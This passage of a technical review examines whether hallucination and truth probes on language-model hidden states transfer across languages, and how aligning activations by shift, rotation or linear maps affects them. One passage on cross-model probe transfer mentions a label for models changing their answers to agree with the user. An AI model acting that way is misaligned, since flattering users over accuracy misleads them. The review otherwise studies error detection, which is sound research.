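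Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to record the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In nearly all other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then worsened towards the output. They suggest that the last layers adapt to English output because English dominates the later stages of training.

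These layers come after the middle layers that the correctness probes rely on. The two findings are compatible because a trained probe can use any direction that separates right from wrong answers, while the logit lens works only once a layer's state resembles the model's final output.

Zhou and colleagues used this finding to develop a method that, for each language, averages the layers that were better calibrated than the last one on a labelled validation set. On the exam questions, this lowered LLaMA3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. In Aya, a model built for many languages, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.11 but AUROC stayed at 0.68, so the method improved calibration but not the ranking of answers by confidence. The method needs labels in every language, so it is not zero-shot transfer.

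The gain was much smaller on MKQA, the open-ended dataset that Kyriakou and colleagues also used. There, LLaMA3's average ECE outside English fell from 0.26 to 0.21, but its English ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.18.

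## Why some English-trained detectors fail in other languages

Datta and colleagues found that English-trained detectors did little better than guessing on factual questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, although detectors trained in those languages worked well. The English-trained detectors did transfer well on exam questions, so the result seems to conflict only partly with that of Kyriakou and colleagues, whose English-trained probes kept most of their performance in other languages.

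### Detection within each language

The factual questions come from mTREx, which Datta and colleagues built from Wikipedia facts. Each question is about a place's capital, country or official language, and there are about 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each type in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The exam questions come from Global-MMLU, with about 2,500 on science and technology and 2,500 on the humanities, in the same languages except Urdu. The models were Mistral 7B and 24B and LLaMA 8B and 70B.

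For each type of question, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The input came from the final layer at the first generated token. One version used the attention block's output, and the other used the fully connected activations. The table gives results for capitals, averaged over the four models.

| Language | Model's accuracy | Activations: in-language | Activations: English-trained | Activations: pooled | Attention: in-language | Attention: English-trained | Attention: pooled |
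|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.79 | – | 0.78 | 0.80 | – | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In-language detection performance fell much less than the models' accuracy. In Urdu, the models answered about a third as many questions correctly as in English, but AUROC only fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On questions about official languages, AUROC was slightly higher in Urdu (0.86) than in English (0.83).

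The exam questions fit this pattern less well. On the humanities questions, the detectors' in-language AUROC fell from 0.79 in English to 0.62 in Bengali, while the models' accuracy fell from 66% to 42%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and, with four options, an accuracy of 25%, so the detectors and the models both lost about 59% of their margin over guessing.

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection stays reliable across languages because it is easier than generating an answer. A detector only chooses between two labels, while a model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary, and Bengali and Urdu tokens are rare in its training data. The paper reports that the entropy of the model's first token on questions about capitals averaged 0.36 in English and 1.38 in Urdu, while the entropy of the detector's output stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 in every language. This is weak support,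 because the detector's entropy measures how confident it is rather than how often it is right.

### Transfer from English

On questions about capitals, the English-trained detectors lost 16% to 35% of their English AUROC, depending on the language and the type of input. With activations as input, their AUROC was lower than that of the in-language detectors by 0.09 in German, 0.15 in Hindi, 0.21 in Bengali and 0.16 in Urdu. The next table gives the English-trained detectors' AUROC on the other questions, also using activations, with the in-language detectors' AUROC in brackets.

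| Questions | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.57 (0.90) | 0.60 (0.76) | 0.64 (0.82) | 0.54 (0.79) |
| Official language | 0.67 (0.86) | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.54 (0.82) | 0.53 (0.86) |
| Science and technology | 0.73 (0.75) | 0.67 (0.70) | 0.61 (0.66) | – |
| Humanities | 0.73 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.66) | 0.60 (0.62) | – |

On the three factual sets, the English-trained detectors averaged 0.58 and the in-language detectors 0.80. On the two exam sets, the English-trained detectors averaged 0.67 and the in-language detectors 0.69. Both groups of sets used the same models, layer and type of detector, and the same languages apart from Urdu, so none of these factors can explain by itself why the English-trained detectors failed on factual questions.

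Sampling several answers may work better than transfer when there are no labels in the target language. Datta and colleagues also tested semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which measures how closely an answer's wording agrees with other sampled answers. On questions about capitals in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.61 and SelfCheckGPT 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for the English-trained activation detector. On the exam questions, the English-trained detector did better than both.

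### Training on several languages together

Pooled training almost eliminated the loss. On the non-English factual questions, detectors that used activations averaged 0.79 when trained on pooled data, 0.80 when trained on the language being tested, and 0.58 when trained on English.

Datta and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of labelled data in the target language restores performance, but they did not test a modest amount. They trained the pooled detector for capitals on about 2,000 questions in each of five languages, so it had as many Hindi labels as the Hindi detector, plus about 8,000 in other languages. The extra labels did not improve performance. If the final layer represented errors in much the same way in every language, they should have helped, unless 2,000 labels were already enough. Pooling saves a developer from maintaining a separate detector for each language, but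 these results don't show that it reduces the number of labels needed in any language.

### Shifts and rotations

An English-trained detector can fail even when correct and wrong answers in the target language are easy to separate. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the English probe classifies an answer as correct if the first coordinate is above 0. In English, correct answers lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and wrong ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The table shows what happens if these points are shifted or rotated in the target language.

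| Change from English | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, ±1) | (−2, ±1) | 1 | 100% |
| Add (3, 0) | (5, ±1) | (1, ±1) | 1 | 50% |
| Rotate by 90° | (±1, 2) | (±1, −2) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rotate by 180° | (−2, ±1) | (2, ±1) | 0 | 0% |

A linear probe trained in the target language would be perfect in all four cases. After the 90° rotation, for example, it would use the second coordinate. Smaller rotations can be harmless to the English probe, whose AUROC in this example stays at 1 up to about 63°.

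The shift leaves AUROC at 1 for a general reason. If the target language adds the same vector s to every hidden state, the difference between a linear probe's scores for a correct answer i and a wrong answer j is

[v·(h_i + s) + b] − [v·(h_j + s) + b] = v·(h_i − h_j)

The shift s cancels, so every pair keeps its order and no pure shift can change AUROC.

This holds only if all the answers come from one language. If the target language added (5, 0) instead, its wrong answers would score 3, higher than the correct English answers, which score 2. AUROC would then fall to 0.75 on a test set with equal numbers of answers from both languages, although it would still be 1 within each language.

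A nonlinear detector has no such protection. Consider a network with one hidden unit that scores an answer as

1 − max(0, 1 − x)

where x is the first coordinate. In English, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −2, so AUROC is 1. After the shift by (3, 0), x is 5 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. Both score 1, and AUROC falls to 0.5. With two hidden units, a network can compute −|x − 2|, which also separates the English answers perfectly. After the same shift, correct answers score −3 and wrong ones −1, so AUROC is 0. A shift alone could therefore have caused the failures on mTREx, where the detectors were neural networks.

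To illustrate their explanation, Datta and colleagues imagine a single number that averages 5 for correct English answers and −5 for wrong ones, but −10 for correct Urdu answers and 10 for wrong ones. With the signs reversed like this, an English-trained detector would have an AUROC near 0 in Urdu. But in their results, only five of the 48 AUROCs for English-trained activation detectors on factual questions were below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.45. Nearly perpendicular directions fit these scores better than reversed ones, and so would a mixture of features in which some reverse and others carry over.

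Pooled training could succeed after either rotation, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. After the 90° rotation, a pooled linear probe could add the two coordinates, as in the English and Khmer example. After the 180° rotation, the same point means "correct" in one language and "wrong" in the other, so a pooled detector would need another coordinate that identifies the language. Hidden states contain that information, and a neural network could use it to apply a different rule in each language.

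### Transfer between English and Arabic

Alansari and colleagues tested transfer between English and Arabic in both directions, using the 772 TruthfulQA questions they kept in both languages. Two of their six models, ALLaM and Silma, were built mainly for Arabic, and the other four were more broadly multilingual.

The detector measures how the hidden state changes through the model by taking every second layer and comparing each with the next one taken. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one would have to move to match those in the other. Averaged over the answer's tokens, these measures give 30 numbers for a 32-layer model. The detector also computes the same measures for attention, adds summaries of the token probabilities, and feeds everything to a network with two hidden layers.

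For the transfer tests, each feature was rescaled separately in each language to follow a standard normal distribution. This removes shifts in individual features between languages, so those shifts cannot explain the failures shown by the AUROC scores in the table.

| Model | Arabic, in-language | English to Arabic | English, in-language | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
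| Aya | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| Ministral | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| ALLaM | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| Silma | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |

Each test set had only 193 answers, so a single score has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The differences for Phi-4-mini are well below that, while those for Silma are far above it.

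Silma's English-trained detector usually ranked wrong Arabic answers above right ones. The hidden-state features seem to be responsible. Used alone, they scored 0.324 on Arabic when trained on English, but 0.758 when trained on Arabic. Many of them must therefore relate to errors in opposite ways in the two languages, much as in the 180° rotation. When Alansari and colleagues removed these features and kept attention and token probabilities, the English-to-Arabic score rose from 0.433 to 0.753.

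Silma's Arabic detectors could work on a new set of questions. One trained on HalluScore, a separate set written in Arabic, scored 0.744 on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions. The English-trained detector failed on those questions even though its training data came from the same benchmark, so the change of language probably did more harm than a change of questions.

However, leaving out hidden-state features is a poor general rule. It lowered AUROC by about 0.02 in five of the six models. The average over all six models and both directions rose by 0.03 only because of Silma.

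Alansari and colleagues attribute better transfer to broad multilingual training, which they expect to align English and Arabic more closely. Phi-4-mini's results fit this explanation, but Aya's fit it only from English to Arabic. From Arabic to English, Aya scored 0.573, the same as the Arabic-focused ALLaM.

A rotation can't explain Aya's asymmetry either, because the angle between the two languages is the same in both directions. The Arabic-trained detector may have learned to rely on features that indicate errors only in Arabic, and the English-trained detector on features that indicate errors in both languages. Testing each feature separately in the two languages would check this explanation.

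These results are also weak evidence of whether English and Arabic share a truth direction. If switching from English to Arabic rotated the hidden states of every layer in the same way, the cosine similarities between layers would not change, so the detector could transfer well even though a linear probe on the hidden states failed. The two languages could also share a truth direction while their hidden states changed from layer to layer in different ways.

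### Explaining the conflicting results

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Kyriakou and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Alansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | weighted average of all | final | changes between every second layer |
| Tokens | last query or last answer token | first generated token | average over the answer |
| Detector | linear | one hidden layer | two hidden layers |
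| Languages besides English | French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Arabic |
| Questions | search queries and exam questions, without options | facts about places, and multiple-choice exam questions | common misconceptions |

The first two studies both used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model explains little of the conflict between them. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, the model's English-trained activation detectors averaged 0.67 on exam questions in other languages, against 0.68 for in-language detectors. This agrees well with the small losses that Kyriakou and colleagues found for the same model on Global-MMLU. On the factual questions, however, the English-trained detectors averaged 0.58 and the in-language ones 0.79. Using a larger model did not help, as English-trained detectors for LLaMA 70B averaged 0.59 on these questions.

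Distance from English cannot be the main reason either. German is close to English, but it had the largest loss on the country questions, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.57. Hindi and Bengali are much further from English and lost little on the exam questions. Distance may still make transfer harder, and Kyriakou and colleagues did not test any language with as little training data as Bengali or Urdu.

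The form of the answer is a more promising explanation, though neither study tested it. On the exam questions, the model was told in all four languages to begin with A, B, C or D, so the first token was normally the same letter for the same choice. On the factual questions, it began with part of a name, often in another script. The final layer's activations determine the next token, so they should be more similar across languages when the possible tokens are the same. Some of the successful transfer could even come from a shortcut, such as the detector responding to the letter A because the model chooses it too often on questions it can't answer.

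A related shortcut may have raised the in-language scores on factual questions. There are few countries and even fewer official languages, so the same answers recur in training and testing. A detector could learn that answers beginning with a certain token are usually right, which would not help when the answer is in another language. The English-trained detectors averaged 0.58 or 0.59 across the four other languages on each of the three factual sets. The in-language detectors scored 0.73 on capitals, where answers are most varied, 0.82 on countries and 0.84 on official languages. The larger drop on countries and official languages therefore comes entirely from higher in-language scores, as expected if the detectors learned this shortcut. Errors in the automatic labels could have a similar effect if they depend on how names are written in each language.

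The final layer may also be a poor place to look for a signal shared across languages, because both *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* and Kyriakou and colleagues found signs that late layers hinder transfer. Datta and colleagues chose the final layer and the first generated token because an earlier study had found no gain from other layers or positions. But that study did not test transfer between languages, and a layer that works as well as any other within English may still be among the worst for transfer.

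The token position seems to matter less. Datta and colleagues also tested three of the models with final-layer activations averaged over up to the first ten generated tokens. English-trained AUROC on the factual questions rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on average, but in-language AUROC also rose, from 0.79 to 0.83, so the gap narrowed only from 0.21 to 0.18. Probes can also transfer when they use a hidden state from before the answer. On MKQA with Qwen3, Kyriakou and colleagues' French-trained probe at the last query token lost at most 0.06 in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, though it lost 0.21 in Japanese.

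The neural network remains a possible cause, because a constant shift in the activations can change its AUROC but not that of a linear probe. Its success on the exam questions shows that it can transfer from the final layer, but the shift may be larger on the factual questions, where the first tokens differ more between languages. Datta and colleagues did not report results for a linear probe on the same activations, which would have directly tested whether the neural network was responsible.

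The detectors most likely failed because they read a layer close to the output and did so at a point where the English and target-language answers began with different tokens. Shortcuts based on common answers probably made the gap larger. The evidence for this is far from conclusive because it comes from comparing question sets that also differ in topic, difficulty and prompt.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

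Repeating the mTREx experiment with Llama 3.1 8B would allow a direct comparison, because both teams used that model. A researcher would keep the questions and labels fixed, change one part of the design at a time, and train both an English detector and an in-language one for each version.

| Change to the original design | Likely cause of the failure if transfer recovers |
|---|---|
| Use a middle layer | the final layer is too specific to each language |
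| Use a linear probe on the final layer | a shift that disrupts the neural network |
| Use the last answer token | the first token comes too early |
| Offer four options and ask for a letter | the answers begin with different tokens |

The multiple-choice version would need new correctness labels, because a model may recognise an answer that it could not produce.

To test for shortcuts, the researcher would also split the questions so that no test answer appears in training. If the in-language score on countries then fell from 0.82 towards 0.60 while the English-trained score stayed the same, much of the apparent transfer loss would have come from memorised answers.

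Experiments should also test the changes in combination. For example, a middle layer might help only with a linear probe if the shift between languages is still large at that layer. If the changes restored transfer to German but not to Hindi, Bengali or Urdu, differences between the languages themselves would become the leading explanation.

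## Aligning the activations of two languages

If changing the language mainly shifts or rotates the hidden states, a researcher can estimate this transformation, undo it and keep using the English-trained probe. This requires text in both languages, usually parallel data, but no labelled errors in the target language.

### Three corrections

In the formulas below, S stands for the source language and T for the target language. A hidden state h is a row of d numbers, where d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

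Mean shift is the simplest correction. The researcher runs text in both languages through the model, averages the hidden states at the probed layer to get μ_S and μ_T, and adds the difference to every target-language hidden state:

h′ = h + μ_S − μ_T

For a linear probe, this only adds v·(μ_S − μ_T) to the constant b. It can correct a displaced threshold but, like any shift, does not change AUROC in the target language.

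Mean shift can also remove a difference that the probe should keep. Suppose the probe predicts whether the model's own answers are right, and the model is right more often in the source language. Even if the languages otherwise differ only by a constant offset, mean shift will correct for more than that offset, because the source-language average includes a larger share of right answers. Datta and colleagues found that one model was right 86% of the time in English and 44% of the time in Hindi. With those accuracies, mean shift would also move every Hindi answer 42% of the way from the average wrong answer to the average right one, and the probe would be about as confident in Hindi as in English. Truth labels on translated statements avoid this problem because the share of true statements is the same in both languages.

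An unconstrained linear map can also rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates. The researcher stacks the hidden states of n parallel sentences as the rows of two matrices, X_T and X_S, and looks for the d × d matrix W that brings each target-language row closest to its translation:

W = argmin ‖X_T W − X_S‖² = X_T⁺ X_S,  h′ = hW

X_T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_T, which gives the smallest W when many fit equally well. Many usually do, because W has 16.8 million entries and 500 sentence pairs supply only about 2 million equations. The map then normally reproduces the fitting pairs exactly, but it removes any part of a new hidden state that lies outside the span of the fitting sentences' hidden states. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty on large entries in W.

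Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so it preserves all distances and angles. The researcher first subtracts each language's average from its hidden states, which gives the matrices A for the target language and B for the source. The cross-covariance matrix M = AᵀB records which target coordinates rise and fall with which source coordinates. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits M into a rotation U, a set of stretches Σ and another rotation Vᵀ. Dropping the stretches leaves the best-fitting rotation:

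M = UΣVᵀ,  R = UVᵀ,  h′ = (h − μ_T)R + μ_S

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, give a small example with two true claims and two false ones. In English, the true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). In Arabic, the same claims lie, in the same order, at (4, 7), (6, 7), (4, 3) and (6, 3). A probe that uses only the first coordinate is perfect in English and no better than guessing in Arabic. The Arabic average is (5, 5) and the English one is (0, 0), so M has the rows (0, −4) and (16, 0). Removing its stretches, 16 and 4, gives R the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Subtracting the Arabic average moves the first Arabic claim to (−1, 2), and the rotation then moves it to (2, 1), its English position. The other three claims also land on their English positions.

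| Correction | Text needed | Free numbers when d = 4,096 | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | comparable text in both languages | 4,096 | position |
| Unconstrained map | parallel sentences | 16.8 million | position, orientation and scale |
| Procrustes rotation with a shift | parallel sentences | 8.4 million | position and orientation |

All three take little compute. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, needed 172 seconds to fit unconstrained maps on 500 sentence pairs. Their method changes hidden states as the model runs, which raised the time per question from 0.71 to 0.80 seconds. A linear probe avoids this added time because (hW)·v equals h·(Wv), so the researcher can compute the new weights Wv once per language without changing the hidden states.

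### Probes on aligned activations

Xiao and colleagues tried mean shift and the unconstrained map on their probes for true and false premises. They computed the mean shift from either about 480 translated pairs or about 7,000 unrelated questions per language. The table gives average transfer accuracy, in percent, for English, Thai and Chinese in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Layer | No correction | Shift from translated pairs | Shift from unrelated questions |
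|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| 17 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| 18 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Mean shift recovered much of the lost accuracy in the early layers. In the layers where transfer already worked well, it added about one percentage point or less for these three languages. Using unrelated questions worked almost as well as using translations, so a language without parallel data can still benefit. Across all eight languages, the unconstrained map brought accuracy close to the in-language level.

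Xiao and colleagues measure accuracy, which can fall simply because a probe's threshold is in the wrong place. Their probes are linear, so mean shift improves accuracy only by moving the threshold. The probe at layer 4 must therefore have ranked questions well even before the shift, when its accuracy was 53%. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes, its accuracy of 75.6% after the shift corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84, which the shift does not change. Before the shift, Xiao and colleagues found almost no transfer at this layer, but a study that reported AUROC would have found fairly good transfer.

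The success of the unconstrained map is also less surprising than it looks. When a linear probe scores the mapped activations, its new weights are

Wv = X_T⁺ (X_S v)

The product X_S v lists the English probe's scores on the English questions, without the probe's constant term. Multiplying by X_T⁺ gives the weights that best reproduce those scores from the Khmer hidden states, so the result is a Khmer probe trained by least squares with the English probe's scores as labels. Xiao and colleagues fitted W on the same questions they had used to train the English probe. A probe with thousands of weights will produce scores that closely follow the true labels on its training questions, so their procedure is close to translating the labelled questions, copying the labels and training a probe in Khmer. Such a probe should perform about as well as an in-language one.

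Xiao and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence that the map captures a linear relationship between the two languages. Fitting the map on pairs from outside the probe's training questions would test this. The larger parallel corpora they suggest using would provide such pairs, but their reported maps use the probe's own questions.

### Khmer probes and projected English

Probes trained on Khmer performed better on activations projected into the Khmer space from other languages than on Khmer activations. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They suggest that the projection removes details in English hidden states that are irrelevant to the task, such as features of English syntax.

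They support this with two measures of how many directions the hidden states occupy. Effective dimensionality is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The participation ratio is (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where the σ are the singular values of the centred hidden states. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions.

| | Effective dimensionality, original | After projection | Participation ratio, original | After projection |
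|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, projected into the Khmer space | 116 | 87 | 26.3 | 19.3 |
| Khmer, projected into the English space | 103 | 97 | 15.9 | 18.1 |

English states become more compact after projection, but this would happen whether or not the lost directions were noise, because the map was fitted to make English states resemble Khmer ones. The formula for Wv suggests a simpler explanation. A Khmer probe applied to projected English is in effect an English probe trained on the Khmer probe's scores. If those scores are close to the true labels on the training questions, the new probe should be nearly as good as an ordinary English one. English hidden states separated true from false premises better than Khmer ones even before projection.

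The best results for some languages in Qwen2.5-14B also came from a probe trained on another language. Thai reached 88.3% with a Chinese probe and Khmer 88.2% with a Malay probe, both after projection. These are the highest scores among several hundred combinations of layer and source language, so some of their advantage is probably luck.

### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also tried to bring the languages' activations closer together by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to translate questions between two languages, for example from Khmer to English, without showing them any answers. They then trained new probes. In Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on true and false premises at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on Khmer-Thai or Lao-English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points, including for languages outside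 the pair.

After the Khmer-English training, in-language accuracy on questions about real and invented entities rose unexpectedly in Chinese, from 93.6% to 95.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. It changed by less than half a point in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues speculate that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms tied to the model's strongest languages. They did not test for such a mechanism, and general improvement from the translation task could also explain the gain in Chinese.

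Fine-tuning takes far more compute than fitting a matrix. It also changes the hidden states, so a developer would have to retrain or at least recheck every existing probe.

### Correcting the model's own verdict

Rotating the activations can also change the model's own answers. Ahmad and colleagues developed RoSh (rotation and shift) and tested it on eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Each prompt was in the same language as the claim and asked for the single word TRUE or FALSE. They measured the model's verdict as the difference between its scores for the two words.

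Every claim in the set follows one of 18 templates, such as "X shares border with Y", although Ahmad and colleagues describe the set as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Almost three quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

They fitted the rotations on 750 claims and tested them on the rest. For each language, they tried the correction at a range of layers and kept the layer that most improved AUROC on part of the fitting data. They then repeated the search with that correction in place, choosing up to three layers in total. They used truth labels to choose the layers but not to compute the rotations. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight models.

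| | English | Other seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| In-language linear probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Model's own verdict after RoSh | 0.870 | 0.859 |

The verdict was 0.046 less accurate outside English. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of this to weaker representations, because even an in-language probe does worse outside English. They attribute the other 0.021 to the model's output stage, which uses the available information less efficiently in other languages. (The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding.) RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average.

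Most of the improvement came from the two smallest models. Llama 3B's score for judging Arabic claims rose from 0.523, close to chance, to 0.841, and Mistral 7B's score for Portuguese claims rose from 0.646 to 0.896. In the other six models, the average gain outside English was only 0.015. DeepSeek 67B still did poorly in Arabic, improving only from 0.642 to 0.658. The method also raised accuracy by 5.6 points on KLAR, a separate multilingual test of factual knowledge, in three models of about 8 billion parameters.

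After the RoSh correction, the verdict was 0.066 below the probe in English and 0.051 below it in the other languages, so RoSh did more than remove the extra loss in those languages. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues tuned the correction for each of the seven languages, using labelled data to search for layers, and did not correct English.

RoSh corrects the model's own answers about whether a statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues trained every probe in the language they tested it on, so they did not test how an English-trained probe would transfer to other languages, for example how it would score on rotated Arabic activations. Their results do show that linear probes can detect truth in all eight languages and that a rotation makes it more usable for the later layers.

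They also ran control experiments to check whether any disturbance of the hidden states would help. The uncorrected and corrected averages in these runs differ slightly from those in the main results.

| What Ahmad and colleagues applied outside English | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.820 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
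| Fitted rotation and shift at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted on wrongly paired claims | 0.621 |

A shift alone raises AUROC here because later, nonlinear layers process the shifted state. The result for wrongly paired claims shows that each claim must be matched to its own translation. Applying the inverse rotation to English claims lowered AUROC from 0.870 to 0.842, as expected if the rotation moves states from one language towards another. However, the controls used the layers that Ahmad and colleagues had selected for RoSh, so another correction might have done better at layers chosen for it.

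### Why the unconstrained map helped in one study and hurt in the other

The unconstrained map nearly matched in-language accuracy for Xiao and colleagues, but in the RoSh experiments it did worse than no correction at all.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting pairs | about 480 | 750 |
| Regularisation | pseudo-inverse, no penalty | ridge penalty |
| Source of the pairs | the probe's own training questions | claims of the same kind as the test claims |
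| What processes the mapped state | one linear probe | the rest of the model |
| Measure | accuracy | AUROC |

Ahmad and colleagues blame the small number of pairs relative to the thousands of dimensions, which leaves the map poorly determined. But Xiao and colleagues had even fewer pairs and used no penalty to stabilise the map. Deleted directions cannot explain much either, because at most 1.7% of a new activation's squared length lay outside the directions covered by the 750 fitting claims.

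The ridge penalty may have caused some of the damage. Unlike a rotation, which shrinks nothing, it shrinks directions with little variance across the fitting sentences much more than directions with high variance.

How the mapped state is used probably matters more. A linear probe depends on a single direction, so errors orthogonal to it have no effect on the probe's score. A model's later layers use many directions, and Ahmad and colleagues replaced the entire original state at up to three successive layers.

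Wang and colleagues show that an unconstrained map can nevertheless help when the rest of the model processes the result. With maps from 500 pairs, BLOOMZ 7B's average accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story rose from 75.0% to 79.9% over seven languages. But they added the mapped state to the original one instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + α·hW

The original information therefore remains available even if W distorts it. They tuned α between −1 and 1 for each language, and the best value was positive for Spanish and negative for Chinese. A negative α subtracts the English-like state, so the gain in Chinese can't simply come from making the activations more English. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) also adds a weighted change to the original state, using one matrix for all languages.

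In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested maps between models rather than languages. They fitted maps between six models on 600 general English sentences and used them to transfer probes for four tasks, including truthfulness and unsafe prompts. With a Procrustes rotation, the median AUROC was 0.88. Ridge regression and other more flexible maps scored between 0.81 and 0.85, although they reproduced the fitting sentences' hidden states more closely. The rotation still scored highest with 20,000 sentences, so a lack of pairs was not the main reason the flexible maps did worse. In general text, the quarter of directions with the most variation accounted for 97% of the total, but up to 40% of a probe's weight was in the other directions. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most.

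This suggests that flexible maps harm a probe less than they harm the rest of a model, but are still worse than a rotation when fitted on text unrelated to the task. Alpman and Altun also trained a ridge regression to predict the original probe's scores directly from the new model's hidden states, which is similar in effect to Xiao and colleagues' procedure. When fitted on general sentences, the regression was 0.034 worse than the rotation. When both were fitted on unlabelled text from the probe's task, they were nearly equal, at 0.903 and 0.902.

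Using many more pairs and fewer dimensions also seems to help. *HalluWord* (2026) reduced the source model's hidden states to 256 dimensions and used a ridge map fitted on about 80,000 responses to transfer hallucination detectors between vision-language models. The average word-level F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, was 84.9%.

The two results on languages are therefore compatible. Xiao and colleagues needed their map to preserve one direction and fitted it on the questions that defined that direction, whereas Ahmad and colleagues needed theirs to produce a complete state that the later layers could process. A researcher could check this by applying an English-trained probe to the RoSh activations under both maps, after fitting the maps on claims that the probe had not seen in training.

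### What alignment cannot restore

A rotation is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information about whether a claim is true. Other fixed maps may lose information but cannot create it. If a model's activations don't encode a fact in Turkish, no alignment matrix will supply it, and the difference of 0.026 between in-language probes in English and in other languages would remain. Mean shift and rotation also cannot restore a truth signal that is weaker relative to the noise around it.

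Alignment can make a correctness probe miss errors that the model makes in one language but not in English. In Datta and colleagues' example, the model named the capital of Irion County correctly in English but not in Bengali. Suppose a probe scores the last token of the question, and a map converts the Bengali hidden state exactly into its English counterpart. The English probe would then predict success, because its input would be the same as for the English question. The more closely the map reproduces the English states, the more it hides such errors. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues encountered this problem, because their labels stay the same in translation.

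Alpman and Altun found a similar problem between models. Their probes transferred well when the label depended only on the text, but poorly when it depended on whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user. For that label, probes trained on the target model reached an AUROC of 0.82, while transferred logistic-regression probes reached 0.62. Part of the gap arose because the models changed their answers on different questions. Fitting the map only on questions that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both might avoid the problem, but this requires correctness labels in the target language.

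Successful alignment is also weak evidence that languages share a truth direction. In the earlier example with separate English and Khmer coordinates, those coordinates would rise and fall together across translated statements. Procrustes would rotate one onto the other, and the English probe would score almost 1 in Khmer even if the languages shared no coordinate.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models each trained on text in one language, with no shared weights. A single rotation aligned the hidden states of two such models. More flexible maps fitted the states more closely but were worse at matching sentences with their translations. When the researchers inserted a rotated English state into a German model during a question about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Models of different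 languages can therefore organise facts in similar ways without using the same directions. The similarity was greater for related languages than for distant ones, which suggests that a rotation may work least well for the languages where an English probe transfers worst without one.

### When target-language labels work better

When translation preserves the labels, the parallel data can also serve as a training set for probes. The 750 claims that Ahmad and colleagues used to fit RoSh had known truth values in every language. Probes trained on those claims averaged 0.910 outside English, compared with 0.859 for the corrected verdict, and did better in all eight models. RoSh is useful for improving the model's answers, but an in-language probe is simpler and more accurate for detecting false statements.

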